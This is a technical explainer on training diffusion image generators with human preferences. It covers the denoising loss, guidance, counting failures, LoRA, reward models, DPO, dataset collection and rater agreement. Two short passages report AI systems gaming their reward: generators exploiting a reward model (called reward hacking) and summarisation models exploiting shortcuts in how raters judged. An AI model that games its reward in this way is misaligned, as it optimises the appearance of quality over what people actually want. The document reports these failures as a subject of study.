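# Training Image Generators on Human Preferences: Rankings, Reward Models and Their Limits

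## Diffusion models and where human judgement enters their training

Many text-to-image generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. They learn to do this from captioned images that developers gather from the web, and the early ones had no other training. Since 2023 developers have added a second stage, in which people rank images the model has made or pick the better of two, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) gives the usual reason for this order, which is that the model first acquires broad abilities from the web data and then learns to match what users want.

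The second stage exists because the first does not measure what people want from a picture.

### Learning to remove noise

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$, drawn afresh for every pixel value from a normal distribution. A step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000 sets how far the blending goes:

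$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ looks like the original photograph and $x_{1000}$ like television static. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image together with $t$ and has to estimate the noise that went in. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise samples:

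$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

Each training step samples an image, a value of $t$ and some noise at random, computes this error, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce it.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler draws pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, takes a small part of that estimate away, adds a little fresh noise $z$ and repeats:

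$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ applies to a single step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the final step. Ho and colleagues took 1,000 steps per image. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models that need 28 to 50. These models add no fresh noise along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the image. Some of them use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. People commonly call both kinds diffusion models, and the difference seldom matters for preference training.

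The same prompt produces a different picture when the starting noise changes, so a rater can look at four or five pictures made from one prompt and rank them.

Stable Diffusion does all this in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained one network to shrink an image to a small grid of numbers and another to turn the grid back into an image. The diffusion model then only has to denoise the grid. They mainly wanted to reduce computation, but they also objected that a model working on raw pixels uses much of its capacity on detail nobody can see.

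### How a prompt steers the picture

A neural network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. This list is the prompt embedding. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network compare every region of the half-finished image with every vector in the list and mix in the ones that match. The loss stays the same, except that the network also receives the embedding $c$ and can use the caption to predict the noise more accurately.

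On its own this gives fairly loose obedience to the prompt, and nearly all systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that draw from a class label. During training they blanked out the label at random some of the time, so one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each step of generation the sampler computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

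$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Setting $w = 0$ leaves sampling unchanged. A larger $w$ pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general, so the samples become cleaner but less varied. Conventions for this weight differ. The textbook-style *Generative Models* (2026) uses a single weight equal to $1+w$, so that 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives ordinary sampling and anything above 1 moves away from the unprompted estimate.

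Guidance is a setting that someone chooses when generating an image. It strengthens the effect of what the model has already learned about a caption, so it can do little for the word "twenty" if the model has learned little about that word.

### What the loss leaves out

Yue and Vance give the example of a request for twenty cream pitchers, which shows the problem well because anyone can check the answer. They had people count the objects in 3,088 generated images without seeing what the prompt had asked for. For requests between two and eight, all five models tended to draw more objects when asked for more. When two images from the same starting noise differed in count, the larger request had produced more objects in 80 to 99% of cases. For requests between twelve and thirty, the best model drew the exact number in 21% of images and the worst never did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's typical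 count stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 objects, more or less regardless of the request.

Commercial systems share the weakness, though the evidence is less clean. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) scored five of them on how close the count came to the number requested, with 1 as a perfect score. None reached 0.75 for requests up to 25 or exceeded 0.16 for requests from 76 to 100. The scores for the largest requests should be treated with caution because human counters agreed poorly on crowds that large. The images also span January 2025 to July 2026, and OpenAI's come from DALL-E 3, a model long since replaced.

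Training does not fix this because the loss only compares the noise the network predicts with the noise that was added to existing photographs. It is never computed on a picture the model has generated, and it has no term for whether one picture is better than another. The loss is lowest when the model's samples for each caption vary in the same way as the real images with that caption. Suppose that only one in ten web pictures captioned "twenty pitchers" shows exactly twenty. A model with the lowest possible loss, sampled without guidance, would then draw twenty pitchers one time in ten. It would also reproduce the mismatches caused by careless captions, and the dull, badly lit snapshots, as often as they occur in the training data. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes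 the problem to models optimising likelihood rather than faithfulness to the prompt.

Ho and colleagues had already found in 2020 that a loss could produce better-looking images while giving a slightly worse result on likelihood. The squared error above is their simplification of a stricter formula, a bound on how probable the model makes the training data, with the weights dropped. On a standard set of small images, the simplified loss gave a bound of 3.75 bits per value, slightly worse than 3.70 for the stricter formula. But it cut the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17. Both losses trained the model to resemble the data, and neither involved human raters.

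The training loss and rare captions only partly explain diffusion models' errors with multiple objects. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 counts better for numbers that occur more often in the captions of LAION-2B, a huge web collection. Because this is a correlation, they tested the cause by training small models on rendered scenes whose contents they controlled exactly. When data was scarce, scene complexity hurt performance more than uneven frequencies did, and counting suffered most. With enough data, the models learned to count to ten, but they still failed increasingly on combinations of colour and number that the researchers had held back from training.

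Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noised grid with the right number of objects already laid out. People found the requested count in 59% of the resulting images, against 4% when only the prompt gave the number. This suggests that the model can often draw the right number of objects but usually fails to translate the number in the prompt into the image. When they fine-tuned the model on correctly counted crowds, large numbers in the prompt still had no clear effect, so better examples were not enough, at least in the form they tried. Feedback that marks attempts as right or wrong would give the model a different kind of information, though it might not work either.

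### A concept, and two places to change it

A count is an example of a concept. Jeong and colleagues use the word for the smallest units of meaning in a scene, such as an object, a colour or a number. In work on changing models, it covers anything a model can learn to draw or avoid, such as a particular teapot, a painter's style or a kind of harmful content. A developer can change how a model handles a concept by modifying the prompt embedding or the network's weights.

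Textual inversion works on the embedding. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, took three to five pictures of an object or style and invented a placeholder word for it. They froze the whole model and adjusted only the vector $v$ behind that word, using the ordinary denoising loss on the few pictures and prompts like "A photo of" followed by the placeholder:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2$$

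After 5,000 steps, the vector can be used in a prompt like any other word, so a user can ask for the object on a beach or as an oil painting. This learned vector is called a soft token. It is useful when an object is hard to describe in words. Gal and colleagues also paid people to describe the objects in up to 30 words, and images generated from those captions lost details such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The method does not change the network, so a soft token can only produce what the network can already draw.

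Changing the weights removes that limit. Full fine-tuning lets training adjust every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves a complete new copy of the model for every variant. A cheaper option is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models but which suits any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two thin ones:

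$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. In the language model GPT-3, one such matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers; with $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues shrank the file they had to save for each variant of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins, and removing $BA$ afterwards restores the original. This is useful in preference training, which usually needs the original model for comparison.

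Neither tool incorporates human preferences. Each determines which parameters training can change, and the training objective is chosen separately. Gal and colleagues used the denoising loss, and the only human input was the choice of a few pictures.

### Two routes from judgements to a changed model

The older method uses a reward model. Developers collect people's judgements of images and train a second network to predict them by scoring each image together with its prompt. When the judgements are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula relates the difference between two images' scores to the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The developers then train the generator to produce images that score highly. The reward model can score any number of new images without anyone having to judge them.

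This route is awkward for diffusion models in particular because the score applies to the finished picture, which the network made in dozens of small steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the network takes the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and its decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero until the last step, when the score arrives. Lamba and colleagues point out that a single score at the end does not show which step went wrong. The pitchers probably went wrong at an early step, since Yue and Vance found that number words take effect in the first few denoising steps.

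Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. For each pair of images that people have compared, it adjusts the generator to make the preferred image more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the generator from before this training, called the reference model. Training against a reward model often uses a reference model too, with a penalty that grows as the generator drifts away from it.

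The two routes differ in practice because the reward model can be wrong. It only estimates what people would choose, and a generator trained hard against it can produce images that score well but that people do not like, which is known as reward hacking. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but in its basic form it learns only from pairs that people have already judged, and those pairs may look less and less like the generator's own images as it changes. Both routes, as Lamba and colleagues observe, rely on the same information about which output people prefer, so neither can make up for judgements that are careless or too few.

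The idea is older than diffusion models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained a reward model on the answers because having people score thousands of hours of play directly would have cost far too much. About an hour of someone's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using 5,000 comparisons for writing style and 60,000 for summaries. The summarising models copied whole sentences, and the team suspected that they were exploiting shortcuts in how the raters judged. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, argued that predicting the next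 word of a web page is a different goal from following an instruction, which is the language-model version of the pitcher problem. Their raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Lee, Liu and colleagues (February 2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, applied the reward-model method to Stable Diffusion. Counting was among the first problems they tried to fix. Raters had accepted only 34.4% of 6,480 images made from prompts such as "five dogs", against 70.4% for prompts that specified a colour.

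## How people's judgements of images are collected

Lee and colleagues asked raters whether each image was good or bad. Most later projects have asked people to compare images. Projects also differ in who writes the prompts, which models generate the images, what instructions the raters follow and which answers the researchers discard. Raters can only choose among the images they are shown, so decisions made before rating begins also affect the data.

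### Prompts and candidate images

People who already use image generators are one source of prompts. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the history of a Discord channel where users typed a prompt, received up to four Stable Diffusion images from a bot and sent one back for refinement. The researchers counted the image sent back as the preferred one. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people generate images from their own prompts and pick the one they like better. In both cases, the person choosing knows what the prompt was meant to produce.

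Enthusiasts write peculiar prompts, though. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined DiffusionDB, a public archive of prompts and images from Discord. About 15% of its prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the website ArtStation. Some prompts are contradictory, such as one for a hyper-realist "renaissance oil painting" of the goddess Isis. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, and this one became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. Raters can judge images against the shorter prompt more easily, but it leaves out the oil painting, so their rankings cannot show which model would have followed that instruction.

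In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the users' wording but selected prompts for variety. They turned each DiffusionDB prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and repeatedly picked prompts according to how many of their neighbours were still unpicked. The 10,000 prompts they selected covered many topics. Without such a step, a few frequently repeated prompts can dominate a dataset. Wu, Hao and colleagues calculated that prompts recurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but account for 34.9% of its comparisons.

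The choice of candidate images matters as much as the choice of prompts. Xu and colleagues took four to nine existing images for each prompt, all from Stable Diffusion. Wu, Hao and colleagues used nine generators and added real photographs. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used 16 generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs, because they thought earlier collections lacked images good enough to represent the top of the quality scale. Low-quality images were already common. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people inspect Pick-a-Pic images, and only about 10% were free of distortions and implausible details. Many of the preferred images in that collection are therefore only less faulty than the images they were compared with.

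### What the instructions ask for

Often one of two pictures looks better while the other follows the prompt more closely. Raters need a rule for such cases, or each will invent their own.

Xu and colleagues told their annotators that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than a match with the prompt. An image that matches the prompt better should rank higher only if its match is clearly better and it is only slightly worse in realism and harmlessness. Wu, Hao and colleagues gave a similar rule, under which the match with the prompt matters mainly when two images look about equally good. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture that shows elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred, malformed one. Ma and colleagues told annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match between text and image.

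Under these rules, an attractive picture of twelve cream pitchers would probably beat a smeared one showing the twenty that the prompt requested. Data collected this way can teach a generator much more about making images attractive than about counting objects. The instructions are only part of the cause. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images without knowing which models made them. They found that such votes are only a weak indicator of whether an image includes every object the prompt asks for.

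Smaller rules also affect the judgements. Xu and colleagues let annotators accept nudity when the prompt called for an artwork, but required them to flag it in images of real people. These annotators also had machine translations of the English prompts into Chinese. Wu, Hao and colleagues warned their annotators that translation could garble capitalised names, and advised them to look up sample images.

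### What each form of answer keeps and loses

Yes-or-no answers suit questions with a clear criterion, but they don't record degree. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove unwanted concepts from an image generator. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, they recommend yes-or-no answers for nudity, because a guideline can define what counts. A painter's style has no such clear boundary, so they suggest ranking images by how strongly they resemble it. Raters then judge resemblance to the style, whether or not they like the images.

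Numerical ratings record how good a person thinks an image is, and they allow comparisons between images from different prompts. But one person's 4 may be another's 3. Liang and colleagues had three people score each image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. All three gave the same score in only about 25% of cases, although in about 85% the highest and lowest scores were no more than one point apart. A scale can also be too coarse to separate two good images, which is a problem when the aim is to make a good generator slightly better.

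Raters can also choose between two images, which removes the need for a scale. Each choice is quick to make and easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how much better the winner is, or why. Raters must also choose between nearly equal images unless they can select a tie. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three versions: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. Two images with ties kept users most engaged and produced the highest agreement between raters. In the finished app, the winner stays on the screen and a new image replaces the loser, so one attractive picture can appear in many consecutive comparisons.

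Asking people to pick the best of several images gives more comparisons per answer than asking them to choose between two, but it leaves the rest unranked. Wu, Sun and colleagues collected 25,205 choices, of which 23,722 were from sets of four and so gave three comparisons each. The whole collection gives 73,602 comparisons, about half of the 145,721 that complete rankings of the same images would have given.

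A complete ranking of $M$ images contains a comparison for every possible pair:

$$\binom{M}{2} = \frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

A single ranking of five images yields $4+3+2+1 = 10$ pairs, because the first image beats four others, the second beats three, and so on. These pairs carry less information than ten separate judgements, since five images can be ordered in only 120 ways, while ten independent either-or questions can be answered in 1,024. One badly misplaced image can also reverse four pairs. A ranking also cannot record a circular preference, where a person likes A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

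Long rankings are tiring, and Xu and colleagues simplified theirs by giving annotators five slots from best to worst, each holding at most two images. A ranking of nine images therefore always had four ties, leaving 32 of the 36 pairs usable. Before ranking, the annotators rated every image on seven-point scales and ticked boxes for specific faults, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. The boxes record some of the reasons for a preference, which a ranking alone does not. Malformed bodies were the most common fault, found in about 21% of images.

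Liang and colleagues recorded the most detail about each image. Their annotators clicked on the faulty spots in the picture and on the words in the prompt that it didn't match, then gave the four scores. They clicked because it is much faster than drawing boxes, and each click on the picture stood for a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. If the prompt was for a yellow cat and the picture shows a black one, annotators would mark both the cat and the word "yellow". The marks are biased towards faces and hands, which annotators marked more often than necessary, partly because people look at them more closely. The researchers had to keep asking annotators to be less fussy.

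### Removing careless raters

Volunteers need different checks from paid staff. Kirstain and colleagues required users to log in with a Google or Discord account, limited how many judgements each could make, and banned people who answered implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before using the Arena votes. Such measures catch people who click at random, but not those who take a reasonable time without paying attention.

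Researchers can test annotators before they start work. Xu and colleagues gave applicants a trial, rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators, and had inspectors check every annotation afterwards. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs of images to produce reference answers. New annotators then had to match these answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time.

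The test also keeps out people with different taste. Someone who looked carefully at every pair but agreed with the artists on 65% of them would pass only about one time in eight. Wu, Hao and colleagues tried to allow for this. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and those with low scores could still get the job by explaining their choices convincingly. The researchers hired 61% of applicants and kept checking at least a tenth of the work.

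### The main collections

| Collection | Who judged | Form of answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score, Wu, Sun and colleagues | 2,659 Discord users | Best of two to four | 25,205 choices over 98,807 images |
| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | Ratings, then a ranking of four to nine | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | 4,375 users of the web app | One of two, or a tie | 583,747 comparisons in the training set |
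| HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Ranking of four for training, nine or ten for testing | 798,090 pairs over 433,760 images |
| RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues | 27 annotators, three per image | Marked regions and words, four scores | About 18,000 images |
| HPSv3, Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus users of the Midjourney generator | One of two; best of four on Midjourney | 1.17 million pairs over 1.08 million images |
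| Arena, Ban and colleagues | Visitors to the website | One of two | About 5 million votes on over 100 models, April 2025 to June 2026 |

The dataset sizes are not directly comparable. HPSv2's training set consists of 107,515 rankings of four images, each counted as six pairs. For its test set, ten people ranked each of 400 larger groups of images. HPSv2's 798,090 pairs therefore come from about 111,500 rankings. ImageReward's 136,892 pairs come from 8,878 rankings, normally made by one person per prompt. In Pick-a-Pic every comparison was a separate decision, so it contains about five times as many separate judgements as HPSv2, although it reports fewer pairs. HPSv3's pair count understates the number of judgements, because most of its newly annotated pairs combine the answers of at least nine people.

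Arena is the largest and most recent of these datasets. Its votes concern models that people were using in 2025 and 2026. HPSv2's images come from models that date from 2023 or earlier, so preferences between them may reveal little about the finer differences between images from current models.

### How far raters agree

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, one averages over every pair of them. If $n$ people judge an item and $n_j$ of them give answer $j$, the agreement on that item is

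$$P = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose nine out of ten people prefer the left-hand image. The majority is 90%, but the agreement between pairs of people is $(9 \times 8)/(10 \times 9)$, or 80%, because the one dissenter disagrees with the other nine.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for groups of raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

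Here $\bar P$ is the average agreement over all items, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When there are two images and each side wins half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2\bar P - 1$.

The image collections generally report agreement as a percentage. Wu, Sun and colleagues measured 63.5% agreement between people comparing images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, and the researchers themselves on 71.2%. For HPSv2 the figure is 78.1%. Ignoring ties, these correspond to kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of about 0.27, 0.31, 0.42 and 0.56, so agreement is a good deal weaker than the percentages suggest. The correction also depends on the number of possible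 answers. Ban and colleagues found 77.8% agreement between people and an automatic classifier sorting prompts into three kinds, which gave a kappa of 0.66, while the similar percentage for HPSv2 gives only 0.56 because its annotators chose between two images.

The higher agreement among raters in HPSv2 than in ImageReward seems to come from the choice of generators rather than from better raters. Agreement in HPSv2 ranged from 61.6%, when raters compared two weak older systems, to 93.1%, when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much poorer GLIDE. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0 it was 65.2%, practically the same as in ImageReward, where all the images came from Stable Diffusion. People agree when one picture is plainly worse, so including bad generators can raise a dataset's agreement.

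Researchers can also raise agreement between annotators by dropping difficult pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence above 95%. They report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for their collection and 59.9% for HPSv2. HPSv2's own figure is 78.1%, so the two teams evidently measured different things and their numbers aren't comparable. Dropping disputed pairs removes mistakes, but it also removes close calls, which are likely to matter in preference training, where the images being compared often come from the same generator and prompt.

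Low agreement may reflect differences in taste as well as careless work. Wu, Hao and colleagues concede that they usually cannot tell whether two annotators disagree because of error or taste. An outsider may also lack information that the user had. When other people tried to guess which image the Discord users had chosen, they were right 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% for random guessing. In Pick-a-Pic, outsiders scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point when either the user or the outsider, but not both, calls a tie. Kirstain and colleagues point out that these outsiders saw only the prompt, which may not have fully expressed the user's idea.

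## How rankings become a reward model

Raters often disagree about which of two images is better, so a reward model learns to predict how likely people are to choose one over the other.

### From a choice to a training loss

The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. A reward model's score $r$ can be negative, so the formula uses $e^r$ as the strength. For images A and B made from the same prompt:

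$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training should make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice, averaged over all comparisons:

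$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the image the rater chose and $x_l$ the other one.

Suppose the prompt is for twenty cream pitchers, and the network gives a score of 1.2 to an attractive picture of twelve and 0.2 to a smeared picture of twenty. It predicts that a rater will choose the attractive one with probability 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater chooses the smeared one, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. The slope of the loss is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so an unexpected choice changes the network more than an expected one, even if the rater was careless.

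Disagreement between raters also shows how far apart two scores should be. If nine people in ten prefer the first picture, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.9, which means a score gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If only six in ten prefer it, the best gap is about 0.41. If everyone prefers it, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets.

### Rankings, yes-or-no answers and ratings

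For a ranking of $M$ images, with $r_1$ the score of the best and $r_M$ that of the worst, the usual loss averages over every pair:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Kim and colleagues put all the pairs from a ranking into one batch, as Ouyang and colleagues did with text. The network then scores each image only once per update, even though each image in a ranking of five appears in four comparisons. They also divide each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, so every ranking has the same weight. Xu and colleagues instead average over all the pairs in their collection, so a ranking of nine images counts several times as much as a ranking of four because it has more pairs.

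The Plackett–Luce model treats the whole ranking as one event. The rater picks the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_M) = \prod_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{M} e^{r_j}}$$

With two images, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With three images scored 1.2, 0.2 and −0.3, the chance of picking the first is 0.63 and the chance of then picking the second is 0.62, so the complete ranking has a probability of 0.39. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.37. The pairwise figure is lower because it treats the comparisons as independent and so assigns 17% of the probability to circular answers, which a ranking cannot contain.

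Both models learn from the same order and often give similar scores. Plackett–Luce fits more naturally when people only pick the best of several images, because its first factor is the probability of that choice. Wu, Sun and colleagues had such data from Discord. They trained their network to raise the score of the image the user chose and lower the scores of the others, without ranking the rejected images.

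Yes-or-no answers need no comparison. Lee and colleagues coded "good" as $y=1$ and "bad" as $y=0$ and trained the score to match:

$$L_{\text{yes/no}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big(y - r(x,c)\big)^2$$

A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the rater said "good" and 0.64 if the rater said "bad". If 70% of raters accept an image, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score can be interpreted on its own, as an estimate of the share of people who would accept the image. Kim and colleagues used the same loss for nudity, labeling images that contain it as 1.

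Developers can also train on numerical ratings, but comparisons worked clearly better in one test. In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), experts rated edited images from 1 to 4 for visual quality and for how well they followed the instruction. A network trained to reproduce the ratings predicted 49.6% of human preferences on one benchmark, while the final version, trained on pairs, predicted 64.0%. The final version also had separate outputs for the two kinds of rating, but a simpler pairwise version without them still reached 60.2%. Pairwise training also did better on a benchmark where people had rated images one at a time, so its advantage did not come only from being tested on pairs.

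### What the score leaves out

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and zero has no special meaning. Ma and colleagues report average scores from 10.55 for the image generator Kolors down to −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but the negative score does not mean that people dislike Stable Diffusion 2.0's images. Scores from different reward models are not comparable either, since each may use its own scale. Wu, Sun and colleagues, for example, multiply a similarity measure by 100 only to make it easier to read.

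The same problem arises between prompts. Adding 3 to the scores of all images made for "a cat" and nothing to those made for "a city at night" would leave every comparison within a prompt unchanged. The training data therefore can't be used to determine whether a cat picture with a score of 2 is better than a city picture with a score of 1. The network's scores still rank the two, because the same weights handle both prompts, but no rater made that comparison. Averages like those of Ma and colleagues avoid the problem because every generator received the same prompts. Ban and colleagues avoid it in training by subtracting the average reward of all images made from the same prompt.

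Beauty and faithfulness to the prompt are also mixed together in the score. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, show this by splitting the score into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

The first part, $a(x)$, is the image's average score over all prompts, which mainly reflects how good it looks. The second, $m(x,c)$, depends on how well the image matches this prompt. In the pitcher example, the attractive picture's 1.2 might consist of 1.6 for looks and −0.4 for the match, and the smeared picture's 0.2 of −0.6 for looks and 0.8 for the match. But the loss depends only on the total difference of 1.0, so it would be the same if the two pictures looked equally good and the first matched the prompt better. If people usually choose the better-looking image, the network can predict most choices without learning to count.

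Su and colleagues propose training on pairs that share an image but have different prompts. For example, a photograph might appear once with its correct caption and once with a caption whose count is off by one. The term $a(x)$ then cancels, so only the match between image and prompt can lower the loss. They made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets of questions about images, which required no new human labels. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary comparisons from ImageReward. Their 2-billion-parameter model predicted 66.3% of the choices in ImageReward's test set, close to the 66.8% of the much larger HPSv3. They then used it to pick the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions. The picked images were correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model.

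Lee and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2023. For each image that raters accepted, they wrote false prompts, such as "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and added a second loss that rewarded the network for giving the true prompt the highest score. This made the network's predictions more accurate on images and prompts outside its training data.

A reward model can also keep separate scores for different qualities. *EditReward* has one output for following the instruction and another for visual quality, and averages them before comparing two images. This raised accuracy from 60.2% to 64.0% on one benchmark but made no difference on the researchers' own benchmark. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a single network that takes a list of words along with the image and prompt. It scores aesthetics when given words such as "light"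 and "colour", and how well the image matches the prompt when given words such as "quantity" and "position". Both methods require raters to judge each quality separately.

### From CLIP features to vision-language models

These losses work with any network that turns an image, usually with its prompt, into a number. In all the projects described here, developers start with a model that has already learned about images from datasets much larger than the preference data.

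The first reward models started from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a text, and training on captioned pictures makes the two vectors similar when the image and text belong together. The design that takes the least compute to train leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a small network on its vectors. A widely used aesthetic predictor works this way, scoring images from 1 to 10 using the image vector without the prompt. Kim and colleagues also leave out the prompt, which is reasonable when the only question is how strongly an image shows one concept, such as Van Gogh's style. Lee and colleagues use both the image and text vectors.

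A small network of this kind trains quickly and needs little data, but it cannot recover details that CLIP's vector has lost. The next step was to adjust CLIP itself. The score in Kirstain and colleagues' model, PickScore, is the inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant $T$:

$$r(x,c) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

Training took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors and raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 60.8% for the original CLIP to 70.5%. Wu, Hao and colleagues built HPSv2 in the same way but trained only the last 20 layers of the image network and the last 11 of the text network.

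CLIP combines the image and the prompt only in that final multiplication. Xu and colleagues chose BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text model, and combined its image and text features earlier, through cross-attention. A small network then produced the score. Trained on the same 8,000 or so prompts, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP reached 63.0%. With only 1,000 prompts, BLIP still slightly beat that 63.0%. But BLIP quickly overfitted, memorising the training comparisons, and the team had to freeze some of its layers.

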